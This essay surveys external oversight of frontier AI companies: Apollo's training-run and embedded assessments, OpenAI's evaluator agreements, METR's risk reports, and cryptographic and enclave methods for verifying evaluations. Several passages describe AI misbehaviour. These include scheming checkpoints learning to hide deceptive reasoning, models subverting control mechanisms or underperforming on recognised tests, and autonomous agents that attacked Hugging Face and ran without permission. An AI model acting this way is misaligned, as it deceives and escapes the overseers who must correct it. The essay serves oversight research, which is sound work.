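An evaluator can also try to catch a problem before the model gets good at hiding it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to study how a model developed during post-training, the later stage of training, when the developer shapes its behaviour and skills. A training-run assessment could cover checkpoints, training data, the rewards the model received, and the developer's response to warning signs.

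Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection in its final form only if it is covert enough to avoid obvious misbehaviour under effective oversight and people cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other circumstances. One of these conditions may not yet hold earlier in training. For example, a checkpoint might openly reason about pretending to share its developers' goals, while later versions have learned to leave such thoughts out. Apollo is very uncertain whether this would happen but thinks it likely, and considers even a plausible chance enough reason to start looking.

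Testing checkpoints is the least intrusive form of assessment. The evaluator can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct access because the evaluator can change the tests to follow up on surprises. Direct access also requires less trust, since an evaluator who only receives results must take the developer's word that it ran the right tests on the right checkpoints.

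Checkpoint tests cannot show whether training rewarded deception, so an evaluator may need to inspect the training data. A checkpoint that deceives people in an artificial test is much more worrying if it also did so on real training tasks and received high scores for it. The difficulty of fixing the problem depends on its cause. A developer can remove one faulty dataset fairly easily, but a slight pressure towards deception spread across hundreds of training environments would be much harder to fix. Apollo worries that teams in a hurry will be tempted to conclude that they have the easier problem.

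Apollo's third proposal is a process review, in which the developer records every significant intervention and what prompted it. Developers often notice bad behaviour during training and respond by adding data or returning to an earlier checkpoint. Each response may be sensible, but together they can select for a model whose faults are hidden. Suppose a developer fixes ten problems, and each fix removes the visible signs but has a one in five chance of leaving the underlying tendency in place. A tester who saw only the final model would see no sign of the ten problems, but the chance that all ten tendencies were gone would be only about 11%.

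A process review might have helped determine whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces, a question Anthropic first answered wrongly. Apollo says that if a developer repeatedly responds to alarming reasoning by training on nicer-looking examples, the result becomes hard to distinguish from penalising the reasoning directly. A company could do this without anyone there thinking of it as pressure on the traces. A log written at the time would be better evidence than a later answer from someone who had to ask several teams. But nobody yet knows how much of this kind of intervention is too much, so reviewers could establish what the developer did but not whether it was safe.

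Apollo argues that outside evaluators are most needed for faults that do not hurt the product, because developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful and know their own systems better than any outsider. It does not present outside evaluation as a way for developers to save money. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the idea, but its argument does not depend on Apollo doing the work.

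### The pledges of September 2026

The case for deeper access became much more urgent after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside a company, or through the company's systems, long before anyone plans to release it.

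Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with an employee's access. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitments but warned that they might not achieve much if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions.

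*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published later that month, recommended that assessments cover at least how developers monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned. It called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising serious concerns. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles included time to fix problems before the findings are published. Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a long one could leave the public relying on a claim the developer already knows is wrong.

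By then Anthropic had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research later prompted calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which he considers much stronger. OpenAI could therefore have met the Accord's terms without fulfilling Altman's pledge.

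The four organisations have different jobs. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Within the limits of that run and the agreed access, METR sets its own priorities and can examine checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and records of misbehaviour. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

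Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to make improvements. It will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less than a report addressed to them would.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts. The lab accepts no payment, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part and rules on any request for more access.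 Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that are for internal use only, and it will see at least one such model. If Transluce found a serious problem in that model and none in the released ones, its public report could be accurate and still mislead readers about OpenAI's situation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so someone with authority over the company would know about the problem. For everyone else, a public report of no serious problems would be evidence about the released models only.

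### What Apollo may see and publish

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is the most detailed example of how access, evidence and publication relate to one another. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full time, that is two person-years, about six times the effort behind the outside review of DeepMind's safety case.

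In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), the team will investigate subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. The paper sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely: training did not reward subversion, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and people would detect any reasoning that led to it.

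OpenAI's version of the second claim is easier to satisfy than Apollo's. As Mowshowitz quotes it, the claim is that strong evaluations and attacks by testers "do not elicit subversion". This describes test results, so Apollo could confirm it by testing the model well. Apollo's own version describes the model, and clean results would support it only if a model with such a tendency would probably have shown it in the tests. A report that confirmed OpenAI's version could easily lead readers to believe Apollo's.

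For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who could explain this material. That is far more than a customer or an ordinary outside tester gets. But an auditor could not establish from flagged behaviour alone that no model ever attempted subversion during internal use, because the most important incidents might be the ones nobody flagged. Anthropic's first search of its own transcripts, for example, missed a serious incident.

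Apollo plans two public reports, one on what training rewarded and one on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. These terms are better for readers than METR's in June, when it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its post on Sol.

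Under a separate rule, Apollo can publish what staff tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the team changed some training data after seeing a model reason about deceiving its graders. If Apollo finds the change in the training records, it can report the change, subject to redaction. If it finds no record, it must ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

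Such a rule is reasonable because the engineer might be mistaken or might know only part of the story, and an attestation makes the company answerable for a statement that would otherwise come informally from an unnamed person. But the rule also gives OpenAI control over the information that Apollo cannot prove any other way. OpenAI might refuse because the story is embarrassing, because it would reveal a trade secret, or because nobody there is sure it is true. Readers won't be able to tell which, although several refusals on one subject would be a reason for concern.

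A developer may also restrict an auditor's conversations with its employees. NPR reports that OpenAI must approve in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. METR had more freedom in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, when it could contact employees privately. An employee who wants to report that colleagues are hiding something is unlikely to do so through an evaluator who must first tell the company.

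Staff may have other reasons for caution. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote an open letter to its oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or to work with outside experts as they used to. This is one side's account, and it does not establish why OpenAI dismissed them. But if colleagues did become afraid to speak openly, even unrestricted interviews would produce less candid answers.

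### Employee-like access and what OpenAI granted

OpenAI defends the programme by saying it gives assessors what they need for particular claims. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the access is deep and covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

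Critics compare the programme with the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce agreed to the terms but wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

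The critics are right that OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised, but this does not show that the assessments are worthless. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular training run rewarded deception may learn more from that run's data than from years of office chat. Broad access matters most when the evaluator does not know what to look for. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots", and an evaluator who can see only what it already knew to request will not discover what it has overlooked.

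In early December the dispute shifted from the terms to how OpenAI was applying them. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks. Nightingale said the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess Apollo's four claims. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

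Chen referred to initial access, so OpenAI may provide more later. Starting small can be reasonable. In July Apollo Research had suggested developing methods through a first project that might examine only the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behaved very differently, or use an old training run whose secrets had lost much of their value. Examining one part of one run might be enough to learn how to inspect training data, and might even reveal that training rewarded subversion there. But it could not show that training never rewarded subversion elsewhere, let alone that no model attempted subversion in internal use.

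If the scope stays this narrow, an honest final report would say that Apollo could not assess most of the claims. Apollo has the right to say so, which protects readers from assuming that all six evaluators supplied substantial evidence just because they took part. The public also learned of the disagreement within weeks rather than having to infer it from a vague report. But an evaluator that complains in public may annoy the company whose permission it needs for further access, so another evaluator might keep quiet.

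### What deep access costs

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests could misuse it or leak ways around the safeguards. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An evaluator who works with several companies might also accidentally pass knowledge from one to another.

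The protection should depend on the kind of secret. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as an important detail of an algorithm. The developer can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own computers and limiting how much leaves them. Those controls don't protect a short secret, because evaluators can remember it, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements or show the secret to fewer people. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team examine the most sensitive material on site, or using AI to summarise material that the company cannot share directly. A summary would protect the secret, but the auditor would have to trust the person or system that produced it. Secure hardware may eventually reduce the need for that trust.

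Deep access also takes up the time of people who know the systems well, whom the developer may need for its own safety work. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the parties spend less time negotiating. One such standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Standard terms would also let readers compare evaluations, which is difficult when every contract is different and most are secret.

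Delay is the burden most likely to make a developer resist an audit. Testing a final model for 20 business days takes four weeks, and a company that expects a rival to release first may be very reluctant to wait that long. Apollo argues that training-run assessments avoid most of this delay because evaluators can work while training continues. For claims about the training process, deeper access could therefore delay release less than a thorough test at the end. Testing safeguards would still cause a delay, since nobody can test the final configuration before it exists.

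Even a thorough assessment will need repeating. Transluce's six-week assessment will cover the tests and models OpenAI had during the visit, and both may have changed by the time the report appears. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not yet settled the details.

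## Technical proof that an evaluation was run as stated

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary interface has to send the developer the test questions, and the developer could later train on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. The evaluator could protect the questions by running the model on the evaluator's own computers, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, which it will seldom do.

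Cryptography and secure hardware let the two sides run the test without revealing their secrets to each other. They can also give outsiders evidence that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's word.

### An evaluation inside a sealed computer

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines two tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing one number in a model's weights produces a completely different hash, and in practice nobody can recover the weights from the hash or build a second model with the same one. The second is an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner should be unable to see or alter what happens inside. The chip uses a secret key to sign a record of the software running in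 the enclave. Engineers call this record an attestation, but it is closer to a certificate, because no person answers for it as someone does for a signed safety claim.

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a company's model produces toxic text. The auditor and the regulator first agree on the questions and the program that scores the answers. The enclave then publishes a certificate of its software and a key for encrypting files sent to it. The company and the auditor each compare the certificate with the fingerprint of the software they agreed to trust. If the two match, the company encrypts its model and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the enclave can open them.

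The enclave computes the fingerprints of the model and the test, runs the test and produces an overall score. It signs a statement linking the two fingerprints to the score and publishes it in a public log. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key, without seeing the weights or the questions.

The company could still test one model and sell another, so the method adds a stage for customers. The company loads its model into a new enclave, which stops if the model's fingerprint does not match the one in the log. Each answer the customer receives then comes with a certificate linking it to the tested model and that model's score.

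Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and used it to test Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model whose weights Meta has published. They ran 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclaves could not use graphics chips and had little memory, so they had to compress the model to about four bits per weight.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary processor, compressed model | Graphics chip, full model |
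|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By the costs in the table, the enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the graphics chip. The paper gives a figure of 21.7 times, but that compares the two machines without enclaves. At the enclave's speed, a hacking test of 100 million tokens, like the UK AI Security Institute's, would have taken more than 20 months. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to be as low as five times on graphics chips that support enclaves.

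Compression also weakens the evidence. The method allows a company to test a compressed model and sell the full one, with a certificate that the compressed model was made from the full one. The certificate doesn't show that the two behave alike. Their rates of toxic answers were close here, but the full model did noticeably better on the knowledge questions. In a test for a dangerous skill, a gap like that could put the compressed model below the threshold and the full one above it.

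### A trial with a commercial model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this way. AVERI, an AI auditing nonprofit, tested it with prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried the same approach in 2024, but according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, they used only public material, so neither risked exposing confidential information.

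The Gemini trial used a graphics chip that supports enclaves, and Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at less than 5%. They now consider legal agreements and code review the main obstacles.

Code review is difficult because each side may bring secret programs as well as secret data. If AVERI cannot read Google's program, it needs another assurance that the program will not copy the questions and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code only if an automatic check shows that the hidden parts use nothing but functions from an approved list. Those functions do things like add numbers and cannot send data anywhere.

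The trial fell short of this because nobody could inspect all the code or check it against the list. Gemini depended on some of Google's private functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders also could not fully rebuild the system software to confirm its fingerprint. Google owned the model and ran the computers, and its own services signed and verified the certificate that helped vouch for them. The questions were much safer than with an ordinary interface, but the announcement's statement that Google cannot see them still depends partly on Google's word.

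AVERI's staff also graded the model's answers. The certificate can support a claim about how the model produced those answers, but outsiders have to rely on AVERI for the grades.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. For an AI model, the statement is that a model with a particular fingerprint produced a particular output from a particular input. The developer first publishes a commitment, which hides the model's weights but stops the developer from changing them later, and then computes a proof for each output. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that anyone with the commitment, the output and the proof can check the statement without seeing the weights or even the input.

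Many of these systems turn the model's calculations into equations between polynomials. If the developer changed a step, the two sides of an equation would be different polynomials, and different polynomials agree at very few points. If their degree is at most *d* and the checker picks one of *q* possible points at random, then

$$P(\text{a false equation passes}) \le \frac{d}{q}$$

A false equation of degree 1,000, tested at a point chosen at random from a billion billion, has at most one chance in a million billion of passing. If the equation passes, the checker can therefore be almost certain that it is true without repeating the whole calculation.

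Producing the proof is much harder. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, or about two months for an answer of 2,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a far faster system, FlashProve, in November. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) gives its speed as 110 tokens per second on one graphics chip for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, or about 18 seconds for 2,000 tokens. These figures do not give an exact speed-up, because the hardware was different and Maverick uses only some of its parameters for each token.

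Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the overhead is still 70 to 95 times. Few companies would accept that for every customer's answer, but many could accept it for a safety test. At 110 tokens per second, a test of 100 million tokens would take one chip about ten and a half days, and a developer could divide the work among many chips.

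Customers could also ask for proofs of a random 1% of answers after receiving them, which would less than double the computing required. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, 100 such checks would miss this about 0.6% of the time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The new method commits to a record of the run in about six milliseconds and then opens a small part of it for checking. Because the rest goes unchecked, a small change to the calculation might go undetected. The opened part also reveals some of the model's weights.

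A proof is also only as reliable as the program that checks it. In August the start-up Attestable reported proving 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that, as of 12 August, the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. Anthropic has released FlashProve's code, so outsiders can look for mistakes in it.

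### How a true result can mislead

Certificates and proofs let outsiders check that a test ran as stated. But the evidence may still not support a claim, which makes the claim fragile in Seth and Sankarapu's sense.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 5% of attack prompts, and its developer wants to show that the rate is no more than 2%. The developer picks 100 prompts at random from a large collection and runs the test in an enclave. The model will give two or fewer harmful answers about 12% of the time, just by luck. If the developer repeats the test with 20 fresh samples, the chance that at least one run passes is

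$$1 - (1 - 0.118)^{20} \approx 92\%$$

The developer then publishes the certificate from a run that passed and does not disclose the other runs. The model, the prompts and the score are all genuine, but the 2% figure misleads readers about the model.

A public log of every run would expose this trick, but only if the developer cannot rehearse on the same prompts outside the enclave. An evaluator can prevent that by keeping the prompts secret and taking part in every run, as the Gemini arrangement allows. The developer could still practise on similar prompts.

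A weak test can mislead even if it is run only once. A certificate can be genuine whether a hacking test had a budget of 10 million tokens or 100 million. A reader who sees only the test's fingerprint cannot tell which budget the evaluator used, or whether the questions had anything to do with hacking, so someone competent has to read the test and vouch for it. Keeping the test secret from the developer also keeps it from independent researchers who might have spotted a flaw. Running the test in an enclave does nothing to stop a model from recognising it and underperforming.

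Customers also need to know that they are using the tested model. A proof shows that an answer came from the model with a particular fingerprint, but someone still has to establish that this is the model sold under a given name. A fingerprint of the weights alone also doesn't cover the filters and instructions around the model, which matter too. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes how auditors can compare certificates with the fingerprints of published code and use public logs to check later what ran on a given day. They would notice any update, but they could not tell from the new fingerprint whether it made the model more dangerous.

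### Who must still be trusted

With an enclave, readers have to trust the chip maker and trust that it will not conspire with the company running the computers. Trask and colleagues note that the lowest layers of the chip's software are closed, so outsiders cannot inspect them.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which certificate to believe. This makes the result more trustworthy but increases the risk that the model or the test will leak. If each of three systems independently has a 5% chance of being broken, the chance that all three are broken is one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is broken is about 14%.

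Security researchers found serious weaknesses in this kind of hardware and its software in 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports a flaw that could lead someone to verify a genuine enclave and then send secrets to a different machine. The flaw affected several products, including a system that Meta uses for WhatsApp. In September, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker with brief physical access to a server could forge certificates from Intel's enclaves. *Mior* (2026) showed that someone who controls the server's software could forge certificates from AMD's enclaves without touching the machine.

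With a forged certificate, a company could claim that it had run an approved test when it had run something else. The Gemini trial used the Intel technology that *DDRop* affects, and it ran on servers operated by Google, whose model was being tested. Nothing suggests that anyone at Google tampered with the trial. But the risk of a dishonest server owner, which cloud customers already worry about, is more serious when the owner also wants a good score. Running such tests in a data centre that the developer does not control would reduce this risk.

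Even a long expert review may leave out the hardware. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, a system for processing users' data privately, but excluded the underlying AMD-based platform. *Mior* later broke the same AMD technology.

Zero-knowledge proofs remove the need to trust the chip maker, but readers still have to trust the mathematics, the program that checks the proof and whoever chose the test.

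### How ready the methods are

In a September 2026 paper, Ansari rated 20 methods for overseeing AI models in use. He rated running models in enclaves with certificates as "near-term", about two to three years away, mainly because providers had not built it into their products. Zero-knowledge proofs needed research and development, which on Ansari's scale means roughly five to ten years. FlashProve appeared less than two months later and makes that estimate look too pessimistic, although it is still a prototype. Enclaves are also moving towards ordinary use. Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing them to keep customers' prompts private. The same equipment could show customers that they are using a tested model, if OpenAI published the fingerprints.

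Methods that work between a company and its customers may fail against a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart found that the vast majority of methods needed years of research before they could be used. They expected simple enclave-based evaluations to be available soon, but warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The attacks of 2026 support that warning. They also thought evaluation science was not advanced enough to verify many important properties, even if the hardware worked perfectly.

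Scher and Thiergart argue that countries can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Inspectors could visit data centres, interview staff and rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Temporary access to the code would also help them tell what the chips are doing. This exposes more secrets than an enclave would, and both sides have to accept the inspectors. But an inspector who reads an evaluation's code can notice that its token budget is too small or that its questions miss the danger.

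## When others may rely on an auditor's findings

An official, customer or journalist who receives an inspector's report usually cannot see the code and test logs behind it, so they must decide how much to rely on the inspector's findings.

A reader who relies on an auditor's findings needs an auditor that is competent to judge the particular claim and independent enough to report an answer the company dislikes. The auditor must also control the wording of its report, since a company that can delete the worst finding can make a sound audit misleading. It must disclose what it did not see, or readers will assume that it checked claims it merely accepted. It must also answer for its mistakes, so that it faces consequences for careless work. Moran and Hinchman argued that a speaker takes on responsibility to the listener, but an auditor usually makes its agreement with the company, not with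 the report's readers.

METR is a good test of these conditions because it has described its own arrangements unusually frankly.

### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It wanted to know whether such agents could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. The report is more than 300 pages long, according to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the agreements.

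Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made small corrections and additions in response, but the companies had no right to approve the text.

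This made METR more independent than before, because some earlier agreements had required it to submit its reports for approval. The exercise also looked at each company over a fixed period, instead of one model just before release, so METR's timetable did not depend on a launch date. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

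The companies still had a good deal of control over the evidence, because they could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. At the top of the report, METR states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But it also acknowledges that the companies removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark these removals.

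Financial auditors face a similar problem when they find small errors in a company's accounts. International Standard on Auditing 450 requires them to consider uncorrected errors together as well as one by one, because errors that are each too small to matter may matter in combination. Readers of METR's statement cannot tell whether METR weighed the missing details separately or together.

METR also wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with the companies, and that this affected its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

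Leaving out weak claims is usually good practice, but it biases a report if the auditor is less strict with those that flatter the company. Suppose an auditor has ten weak claims that are flattering and ten that are unflattering. If it drops four of the flattering claims and eight of the unflattering ones, readers will see six flattering claims and two unflattering ones, even though the auditor could defend every omission. Nothing METR has published suggests that it did this, but only someone who saw the discarded claims could check.

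### What a silent exit hides

Until a company approved the release of its confidential information, it could leave the exercise for any reason without the public hearing about it. METR wrote the private reports before asking for this approval, so a company could read its own report and then decide whether to stay.

Suppose 100 companies went through such an exercise and 30 of them received alarming private reports. Eighteen of those 30 leave. Seven of the other 70 also leave, for unrelated reasons such as staff shortages. Of the 75 companies that remain, 12 (16%) have alarming reports. A reader who assumed the 75 were typical of all 100 would underestimate the true rate of 30% by almost half, even if everything METR published about them was correct.

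If METR announced each departure, readers would have reason to suspect the companies that left, because 18 of the 25 that did so had alarming reports. Companies with good reports would then want to stay. Grossman and Milgrom described this unravelling, which works only if readers know who has chosen to stay silent. The names of METR's four participants do not by themselves show whether a fifth company started and left.

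The option to leave can also affect the report on companies that stay. A company that can leave without embarrassment has leverage when it asks for a redaction, because if it left, the evaluator would lose much of its evidence and the company would lose little. METR does not report any threat to leave, but a company would hardly need to make one if both sides already understood this.

METR had a reasonable case for letting companies leave without this being made public. It could not make anyone take part, and a report on four companies that could have left is more useful than no report. It could reduce the bias in future exercises by letting companies leave but naming every company that started. Some companies might then refuse to join, but their refusal would not depend on what METR had found.

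METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, described the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier independent study of catastrophic AI risk. It added that the project had produced a statement about the limits of the risk "without the caveats needed by previous projects". METR was not necessarily contradicting itself, since those caveats may have concerned the evidence rather than the terms of the exercise. But a donor who read only the *Progress Report* would not have learned that companies could leave silently or that working relationships had affected METR's judgement.

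### When METR tells the public not to rely on it

METR was more cautious about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the evaluation before publication. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review would only check for confidential information, and the review did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore wrote that the public should not take the evaluation to mean that it could rely on METR for robust formal oversight or accountability.

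OpenAI's right to block conclusions matters even though METR reports no attempt to use it. If a company would block unfavorable conclusions, readers will see either favorable ones or nothing, so a favorable conclusion is weaker evidence than it would be from an evaluator that nobody could stop. METR's staff may have had good reason to trust the informal understanding because they knew the people involved, but outsiders have only METR's account of it.

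In 2024, when some people were describing METR as an auditor, it replied that nobody should think it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and called that work informal pilots or research collaborations. Under its confidentiality agreements, METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. There was no formal expectation that its findings would affect the decision to release the models. METR also lacked the access to do a proper audit, since it could not train GPT-4 further or test the final version.

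Some of this had changed by the time METR tested Sol. METR had access to both the final version and one with fewer safeguards, but it still had no duty to warn the public. Readers tend to call such work an audit whatever the evaluator calls it. In September 2026 Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI about its rogue agents and called the work of METR and Redwood Research an "independent audit". He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted their access to any information. Readers need to know this before they rely on an evaluation, so it should be public without a senator having to ask.

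METR's reviews of other companies' arguments show how an evaluator can tell readers in advance when they may rely on its findings. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence. It also stated that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report. Readers therefore know which conclusions outsiders cannot check and that METR's silence about the omissions is not approval.

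In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues for going as far as possible in this direction. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to read the evidence and judge the difficult scientific questions for themselves. They could then also tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. For its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, METR published a description of its methods but not its prompts or code.

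Publishing evidence helps most people only indirectly, since few customers will read 300 pages. A specialist who reads them can warn the others, as long as the important evidence has not been redacted. But in METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside specialists still had to rely largely on METR's judgement.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

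On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about how AI companies should work with outside evaluators. The signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI.

The signatories want evaluators to be independent and to have full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and its payment must not depend on what it finds. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.

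Evaluators should publish their methods and findings, the access they had, and the terms they worked under. A company could ask for redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only for a limited time. Evaluators need access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, and they should be able to speak promptly and directly to its board. They also need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.

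METR's pilot met some of these conditions. METR disclosed the terms and kept the final say over its text, but it let companies redact any confidential information about themselves, for any reason. The letter's limits on redaction would have stopped a company from removing a detail merely because it was embarrassing. The conditions do not mention silent exit, but an evaluator required to disclose the broader terms of its work would presumably have to mention that option, as METR did.

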